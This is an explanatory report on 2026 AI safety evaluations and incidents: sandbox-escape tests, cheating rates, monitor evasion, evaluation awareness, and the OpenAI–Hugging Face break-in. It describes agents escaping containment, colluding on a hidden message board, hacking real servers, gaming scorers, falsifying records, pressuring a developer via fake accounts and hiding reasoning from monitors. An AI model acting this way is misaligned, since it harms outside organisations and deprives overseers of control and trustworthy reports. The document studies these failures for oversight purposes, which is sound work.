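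Siren distinguishes between a model reaching for outside resources, using them, and using them without any reasonable claim to permission. A headline might call all three escape. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the newest Claude models reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used outside resources without reasonable permission in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The 3.1% that Pogorelec reported probably refers to use of any kind, since it lies between the newest Claude models' ranges for reaching outside and for use without permission.

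The improvement is large, but how reassuring it sounds depends on the measure used. Kovacs (2026) specified in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the results came from controlled tests, but someone who saw only the headline could conclude that the new model hardly ever goes outside its sandbox. In Siren, recent Claude models went outside their sandboxes, or tried to, in at least a fifth of scenarios.

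In Siren, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the standing instructions described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access. Adding a tool for reporting flaws and a check on commands before they ran brought misuse to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that none of these rates is the probability of misbehaviour in real use, and it isn't sure why the newer models do better.

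The security company Gray Swan tests AI models for a different kind of misbehaviour, cheating on ordinary tasks, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to finish the job. In one example, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

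Mythos 5.2's 3.1% and Astra's 0.8% come from different tests, so they don't show that Astra, OpenAI's model, is about four times safer. Anthropic counted the use of things outside a sandbox, in scenarios where the company had planted both the temptation and the way out. Gray Swan counted several kinds of cheating, some of which, like deleting the file, required no escape. The same model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Mythos 5.2 can fairly be compared with Mythos 5, and Astra with Gemini, because each pair took the same test.

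Measured rates of what seems to be the same behaviour can differ a hundredfold. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) notes that NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a well-known set of cybersecurity exercises, while another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis' own audit of 22 models found it in 37.1% of successful runs under ordinary instructions. NIST's denominator included failed runs, which explains some of the difference, and the audits also covered different models and tasks. Stricter instructions cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but raised it in four models.

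In July, AISI studied cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. All five models tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

Rates from everyday work look much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reported that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. It also reported no sign of prolonged strategic deception. This figure is compatible with the Siren results because a model has no reason to overstep in most outputs. Even a rare event can matter a great deal when a model produces millions of outputs.

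AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code. The model deceived a person outside the test, though it did so while pursuing a task that AISI had set.

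### Where the openings came from

Human choices or mistakes created much of the opportunity for these incidents. In the four cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic disclosed, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

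Anthropic's search for such cases is a reason to be cautious about clean results. It first examined about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic identified it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

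Four in 481 million is a poor estimate of the risk because the total includes a vast number of runs in which the model had no internet access and so no chance to break into anything. A better estimate would count only the runs in which it had that chance. The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked a similar case in its own records, but it doesn't show what other developers would find in theirs.

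Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports more reassuring results from recent internal tests that used the company's own sandbox tools. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources. It did find setup errors that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. A policy that addressed only cleverer models would therefore miss careless configuration, which is an important part of the problem.

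### Monitoring and suspected tests

If a model leaves its sandbox, the next safeguard is detection. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

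The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. If it attempted an escape in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. So the result shows a weakness in one kind of monitoring, but a headline saying that the model "evades detection 45% of the time" would be wrong.

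Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down, which is a problem for monitors that rely on reading it. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out the steps. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often this happens in real use, and still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

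Evaluation awareness makes good test results less reassuring, and it can be very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases in one evaluation, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test.

Suppose a model completes 100 test runs without misbehaving but suspects a test in 96 of them. Only the other four show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is what matters most. A model that misbehaved half the time in that state would still have a one in 16 chance of behaving well in all four runs, so the clean record may be weak evidence of how the model behaves when unsuspecting.

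This is a worst case, because AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, even if it wasn't convinced, and a suspicious model may behave exactly as it would otherwise. The 96% also doesn't apply to every test. The earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different evaluations, so they don't show that awareness tripled.

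It would be more useful to measure whether suspicion changes what a model does. Anthropic tried to get closer to this by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits. In 43% of transcripts, an automated judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without that information readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

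The same uncertainty applies to why the newer models improved. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the summer's incident. According to XenoSpectrum, the two disagree about whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or test awareness. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the weakened sandbox raises the same question. Researchers could investigate by varying how realistic a scenario looks while keeping the temptation the same, and checking whether the rate changes.

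### Judgements about persistence and harm

There are fewer experiments and more expert judgements on the last links in the chain. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous AI abilities, was a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge. It covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

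The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that these agents "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. This is a serious finding about systems already in use, but "plausibly" is weaker than "probably", and starting a small deployment is much easier than keeping it running once people try to shut it down. METR did not conclude that a rogue deployment had happened.

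The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It gave no single probability of a future loss of control because experts disagree widely. Although this sounds more reassuring than the assessment described above, the two are compatible because the international report sets a high bar for loss of control. Neither assessment covers the models released since or the July intrusion.

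In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. It listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. These are a company's assessments of its own products, and Anthropic published no number for the change that an outsider could check.

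| Step | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal or motive (G) | Unauthorised use of outside resources in 0.6% to 1.6% of Siren scenarios for the newest Claude models, against 25.8% for Mythos 5 (杨) | How often this happens without a planted temptation, and why |
| Ability (A) | Claude Opus 4.6 set up working copies of Qwen in 81% of attempts (Palisade Research) | Whether a closed model could get its own weights out |
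| Opportunity (O) | Four incidents after setup errors gave Claude models internet access (Anthropic) | How often other developers make such errors |
| Detection fails (D) | Mythos 5.2 left the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out (凤凰网) | How models behave when they don't suspect a test |
| Activity persists (R) | Internal agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment (METR) | How long one would survive attempts to remove it |
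| Serious harm (H) | Systems in early 2026 lacked the capabilities for loss of control (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Whether that is still true of models released since |

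## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, most of the steps from an AI's goal to actual harm occurred in a single incident on real computers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents running on those models got out of their confined environment, worked together without permission, and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's decisive alert came six days after the break-in ended.

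Accounts of the incident changed a good deal over the next six weeks. Hugging Face first described an unknown attacker. OpenAI then identified its own models as the cause, while a more sceptical reading was that the people running the test were at fault. On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a long report that readers can use to check the early claims.

### From a missing file to a break-in

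According to OpenAI's technical report, the behaviour began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in an internal service that many agents used, asking others to "upload if found!" OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation, but others found the note and left their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

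An OpenAI team noticed both problems around that time, but the leaders who handled security incidents didn't realise how significant the messages were. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI fixed a flaw that the agents had used. It also rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

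The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw, and no other, to retrieve a secret string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products, to measure the models' full capabilities. It started tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. Many agents probably had tasks with no legitimate solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

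On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

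The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July some of them gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, and an alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the tests.

### The first disclosures

Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it before anyone knew whose AI it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model that had none. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

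Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported this version on 20 July. Readers would probably have pictured a criminal with a powerful new tool. A day later it turned out that no criminal was involved. The actions were the same, but the threat model had changed from deliberate misuse to an accident in a company's own laboratory, which calls for different remedies. Banning hackers from commercial AI services, for example, would not have prevented this attack.

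OpenAI was surprised to learn that its own agents were behind the attack. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, after an internal alert, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled them because they had turned up in the attack. That was how OpenAI learned that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

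In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and acknowledged running them with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also mentioned safeguards, noting that models were becoming more capable of such operations, particularly when developers remove the safeguards. Other coverage put more weight on the escape. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) opened with two models that "broke free of their constraints". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published on 27 July for corporate security chiefs, stated that "No human directed the attack."

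OpenAI did not mention the message board in its first account. It first disclosed the board in a conference talk on 5 August, as Fortune (2026) later reported. The public therefore discussed the incident for two weeks without knowing about its most unusual part.

### The case against "rogue AI"

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* objects to the more dramatic language, arguing that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". It asks readers to separate the models' own actions from the access that their surroundings gave them, and to check both against the facts that Hugging Face has confirmed. This separation is useful because "The AI broke free" describes only what the models did, and leaves out that people had given them an attacking task, weeks to act unsupervised, and a connection to a vulnerable service.

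The August reports strengthened the case for human error. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It had also seen warning signs since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those signs, which was fair, since a response in May or June could have prevented the attack.

But human error explains only why the agents had the opportunity, not why they took it. A bank's managers may have been wrong to install weak locks, but they would still want to know why their own staff broke them.

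The attack was real, although OpenAI's first account of it reads a little like an advertisement in places. The account stressed the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to them, so a cynical reader might suspect that OpenAI used the story as marketing. But Hugging Face announced the attack before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so OpenAI can't have invented it. The incident also disrupted OpenAI's own work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had halted some of its training, and on 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

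### The two reports of 26 August

OpenAI's technical report covers April to July and focuses on the security failures, the training and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did and wrote, mainly during one week. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

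Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. How alarming this is depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. If it started 20,000, only 6% found the board. Of those that did, 58% joined the attack, but of the 533 agents on the board when the attack took off, over 90% joined. Writers could use these figures to report either that a small minority of agents misbehaved or that nearly all of them did. The 90% figure is more informative about what agents do once they meet others that are already attacking, while the 6% partly reflects how many had any reason to look for the board.

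METR also revised the explanation of the agents' motive. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. So they looked for a way to fool the program, and many went into Hugging Face for clues about how it scored answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have cheated their way to a perfect score without the attack, by submitting flags they already knew how to generate.

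Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer in their written reasoning, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' work. An AI model assigned those labels, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully. OpenAI's report still puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions. This difference in emphasis matters for prevention because hiding the answers more securely would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

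The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would mean manipulating a real person. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

The agents rarely set out to deceive people. METR found attempts to hide what was going on, such as harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious code, but most of the deception targeted automated checks, especially the scorer. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of what an agent had done, all of them small and obvious tests. This is reassuring about the agents' aims but less so about oversight, because a technique that fools a scorer could also mislead a person who relies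 on the same records.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. METR found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The reports may be referring to different records, but METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and couldn't comment on it.

METR disclosed the limits of its work. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the seven questions. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although METR reported that any important removals were marked. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

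The investigators had only six days, and the transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they had little alternative to having GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read most of the material. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, so its reading of the evidence might not be impartial. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have.

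OpenAI called the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's own evidence shows that some of the behaviours behind it were becoming more common. The agents' most serious unauthorised communication increased over the course of a training run, and so did their probing of systems outside their task. In some cases training had rewarded this behaviour.

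OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". The investigator kept this personal opinion separate from the joint report, and a journalist who attributed it to METR would overstate its authority.

### Common claims about the incident

There is little evidence that the AI wanted its freedom. The motives METR found concerned the test, the scorer and helping other agents. Some agents ended their own runs, or took risks likely to ruin them, to get information that might help others cheat. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That would be odd behaviour for an AI trying to survive. A model's written reasoning isn't a perfect guide to its motives, but here the agents' actions support the same conclusion.

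OpenAI had started the 1,200 agents itself, and they recruited others that were already running, but a reader might also take the number to mean that the model had copied itself 1,200 times. The agents did put small control programs on Hugging Face's servers, but these were ordinary scripts, not copies of the model. Hugging Face's early reference to "self-migrating" controls described the channel for sending instructions to the hacked machines, though it is easy to misread as a reference to the model copying itself.

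These accounts describe stolen credentials, code and data, but none reports that weights left OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report doesn't seem to rule out a theft of weights explicitly, however. A clear statement would be useful, because agents had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI later quarantined the main model's weights, which was a sensible precaution and isn't evidence that a copy had got out. On the present evidence, the incident was a sandbox escape and a serious break-in, but not self-exfiltration or self-replication.

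The Cloud Security Alliance was right that no human directed the attack, in the sense that nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face. Their instructions limited them to one flaw in one program. But people had chosen an attacking task, removed the usual safeguards and trained the main model to be unusually persistent. Other agents also gave plenty of direction. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods. In an example from OpenAI, an agent paused because its next step would be unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

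OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, and the agents got around the block using previously unknown software flaws, so it is also wrong to say that the company had merely misconfigured its test. OpenAI's mistakes were mostly of other kinds, such as relying too heavily on one barrier, setting impossible tasks and missing warnings. An organisation that responded only by checking its settings would still be exposed to a model that can find new flaws.

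The scale of the agents' cooperation was new, although cheating and the use of passwords that people had carelessly left online were not. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". METR judged that the group had reached some milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have, for instance because some agents gave up their own chances to run experiments for the benefit of the rest. It was less sure how much the cooperation helped overall. The agents often got in each other's way, and in the week METR studied, they never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for.

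The incident also provided evidence of persistence, the link with the weakest evidence from tests. OpenAI's rebuild in early July erased the first message board, but a new one appeared within two days. The company notes that the main model had trained while the first board existed, and it thinks training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. None of this required any single agent to survive, so shutting down the agents was not enough. What they had left behind and what the model had learned could start the problem again.

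### Where the first accounts went wrong

In its account of 21 July, OpenAI overstated the strength of its defences. It called the test environment "highly isolated", although agents had been finding ways onto the internet since May. It also credited its security team with discovering the activity, which was true of the alert on 19 July but left out the earlier warnings.

It also credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion and cut off access, but by then the attack had largely faded. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, including all eleven it had identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended the runs, but couldn't establish what it was.

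The same account mentioned the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol before the other model, which it described as "pre-release". Readers could easily conclude that a product on sale and one about to go on sale had carried out the attack. A week later OpenAI clarified that it had never intended to release the second model. METR then found that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5%, a much smaller share than the first account suggested.

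In other respects, the early accounts understated what happened. OpenAI didn't mention hundreds of cooperating agents, the trouble in May and June, or the administrator access that agents had gained to its research cluster. Hugging Face came closer on 16 July, when it described a "swarm" of automated activity without knowing where it came from. Phrases like "two models broke free" then obscured the scale again, because one model can run as hundreds of agents at once.

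Accounts differ even on how long the attack lasted. The Decoder reports two and a half days for about 17,600 actions, while Dubach reports roughly four and a half days. The shorter figure fits the break-in alone, and the longer one probably includes the preparations.

Some of OpenAI's later reassurances should be read with similar care. It reported that the instructions and software used in its products can reduce a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That figure comes from preliminary experiments after the event, and without the starting rate readers can't tell how often the model would still compromise systems. OpenAI also believes that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It may be right, but it designed the improved monitors knowing what to look for.

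### What other organisations disclosed that summer

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs. Four of those six runs had attacked the same target.

Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. Neither this rate nor the count from the wider search measures the chance that Claude will attack someone when a test is accidentally connected to the internet, because Anthropic did not report how many of the runs had a working connection. The fourth incident brought the total to seven runs.

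All three incidents affected real systems. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

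PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) had an accurate headline, but Anthropic's own explanation of the incidents was the bigger problem. In July, Anthropic argued that they were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had believed that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that claim in September, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

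To test whether the supposed belief mattered, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

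The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September assessment but opened with something close to the July explanation: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." The first half is right, but Anthropic had just withdrawn the claim in the second half, so in this case the coverage was more reassuring than the company's own account.

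METR is now investigating the Anthropic incidents too. It has an initial eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and access to transcripts from outside the incident dates. That should make it easier to tell whether the incidents were isolated.

The third major disclosure came on 4 August from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had run the test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer. Anthropic noted later that month that the Institute had provided internet access on purpose, so the model exceeded its authority without having to defeat any barrier to the internet.

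| Disclosure | Internet access | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents defeated the barrier | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of them in the attack, out of tens of thousands started |
| Anthropic | Left open by mistake, while the model's instructions denied that it existed | Seven runs in four incidents, after searches of 141,006 runs and then about 481 million transcripts |
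| AI Security Institute | Provided on purpose | Nine of 43 runs with unsanctioned actions |

Counting these incidents together as "AI escapes in 2026" would be meaningless, because only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier that was working as designed. The remedies differ as well. Checking the connection before each test would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it wouldn't have helped the Institute, which knew about the connection and needed firmer limits on how the model could use it. OpenAI needed stronger barriers and someone with the authority to stop the test when the first warnings arrived.

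## How news reports and podcasts change a technical finding

A technical finding usually passes through several people before it reaches the public. The developer chooses what to disclose and how to word it. An editor shortens the result to a headline. An interviewer asks an expert what will happen next, and someone posts the most striking half-minute of the answer. Any of them can leave out a condition that the finding depends on, and the next person often works from the shortened version.

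When news coverage lacks a technical detail, it matters whether the journalist or the developer left it out, because a journalist can't report what the developer never disclosed. Until OpenAI disclosed the agents' message board, for example, even a careful reporter could not have explained that hundreds of agents had worked together in July.

### Exaggeration that begins at the source

The best measurements of how news coverage changes a finding come from health research. Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories about the same research (*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, BMJ, 2014). They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article, for example by advising people to change their habits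 when the researchers hadn't.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues found that news stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the press release had already done so, though journalists also added some exaggeration of their own. This doesn't prove that the press releases misled anyone, since press officers and reporters may have been tempted to exaggerate the same findings. The study also found little sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so the universities may have gained nothing by exaggerating.

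Exaggeration at the source is harder to measure in AI. Sumner and colleagues could use the journal article as their standard, but an AI company often runs the test, writes the technical report and publishes the announcement itself. Comparing the report with the announcement would miss any exaggeration that appears in both. Apollo's claim that models "readily engage" in scheming, for instance, was in the abstract of its own paper. Unusually, outsiders read the raw records of the July incident, so readers can check the company's first account against the outsiders' findings.

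### What AI news is mostly about

Until late 2024, loss of control was a small part of AI news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used an AI model to find the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk and to sort them by subject. Half of these (50.6%) covered risks to society, such as job losses and election deception, and a third (32.9%) covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.24% covered existential risks, a category that included human extinction, misaligned AI and loss of control. These roughly 1,180 articles made up under 3% of the full sample.

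The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. These differences are tentative because the AI model that sorted the articles scored only 0.60 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with human coders. However, Allaham and colleagues reported only the categories in which the model caught at least 70% of the relevant cases.

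*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries. Its sorting was more reliable, with a score of 0.90. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Australian outlets wrote the most about malicious use of AI (38.6%) and American outlets the least (31.1%). Coverage of unsafe or failing AI systems was most common in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%).

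In the United States, outlets with different politics also described the safety of AI systems differently. Left-leaning outlets tended to describe products that didn't work well enough, such as a chatbot with "crude guardrails", while right-leaning outlets wrote more about catastrophe, including a "loss of control over human civilization". So two Americans could both learn from the news that AI is unsafe but have quite different threat models in mind. However, this contrast comes from selected examples, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from outlets rated as right-wing.

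Most of the articles sought for each study are missing from its sample, often because of paywalls. Both samples also end before Apollo's tests of o1, the blackmail studies and the intrusions of 2026, so they cover AI news from before most of the escape stories appeared.

### Dwarkesh Patel's three "civilizations"

In late August 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published an essay retelling the July incident, after spending three days reading the 129 pages of reports from OpenAI and METR. The essay opened with "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" that had risen and fallen inside OpenAI, and it went viral.

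Much of Patel's account was accurate. The three "civilizations" correspond to real events: the first to the agents' first message board, the second to the second board and the attack on Hugging Face, and the third to the later agents that took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. Patel explained that the agents already knew how to produce the answers before they attacked, which most early coverage had got wrong. Patel also pointed out that no outsider had investigated the takeover of the cluster.

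Most of the drama came from Patel, who named two leading agents after Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great and joked that the Mafia would envy the agents' silence. Patel described one agent as "delighted" by the "underground brotherhood" it had created, and said the newer agents weren't going to "miss out on the fun". But some of the drama was already in the records. The agents' messages used words like "collective" and "swarm", and one agent responded in capital letters to the discovery of the message board.

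Patel also added the factual claim that the agents could have copied their own weights out of OpenAI, though Patel doubted that they had. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon replied that the machines the agents took over were separate from those with access to the weights. This is an employee's comment, not an official finding, but it is useful evidence on a question that OpenAI's report left open. Patel added the reply to the essay and removed "access" from a sentence that had said the agents had the "access and capability" to take their weights. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, a column in a technology newsletter, had quoted the earlier wording, so its readers saw the claim without the correction.

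Patel's argument for the claim was also weak. Patel asked why the agents couldn't build a "self-respawning fleet" at OpenAI if they could build one on Hugging Face's servers. The Hugging Face fleet consisted of small control scripts, but a working copy of the model would also have needed the weights and specialised hardware.

### The critics, and which parts of the dispute are factual

Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reported two of the main objections to the essay. The economist Christian Catalini wrote, "The model did not want to escape", and argued that talking as if it did "points attention at the wrong problem". He sees the real problem as a race between laboratories in which security only slows them down. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also thought the essay could distract people from OpenAI's lax testing, and worried that some readers would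 conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights.

A third critic, the mathematician Ann Dooms, argued in an article for her university, VUB in Brussels, that OpenAI had encouraged Patel's framing by saying its models had "gone rogue". She thinks the agents had no malicious intentions and simply exploited a poor system for scoring and monitoring them.

Patel replied that people can call the agents programs if they like, but that their behaviour was "impossible to make sense of" without the concepts of intention, motivation and collaboration.

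The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. OpenAI's carelessness is documented, and Patel acknowledged it, calling AI training "kinda sloppy" and OpenAI's scoring lazy. The fair criticism is that a story centered on Philip and Alexander gives too little attention to the engineers who ignored the warnings.

Dooms' explanation is only partly right. She wrote that the agents went to Hugging Face because it might hold solutions to the test. METR found that they already had the answers and were trying to fool the scorer, so stricter scoring alone might not have stopped them. But OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour, which supports Dooms' broader point that models learn whatever raises their score.

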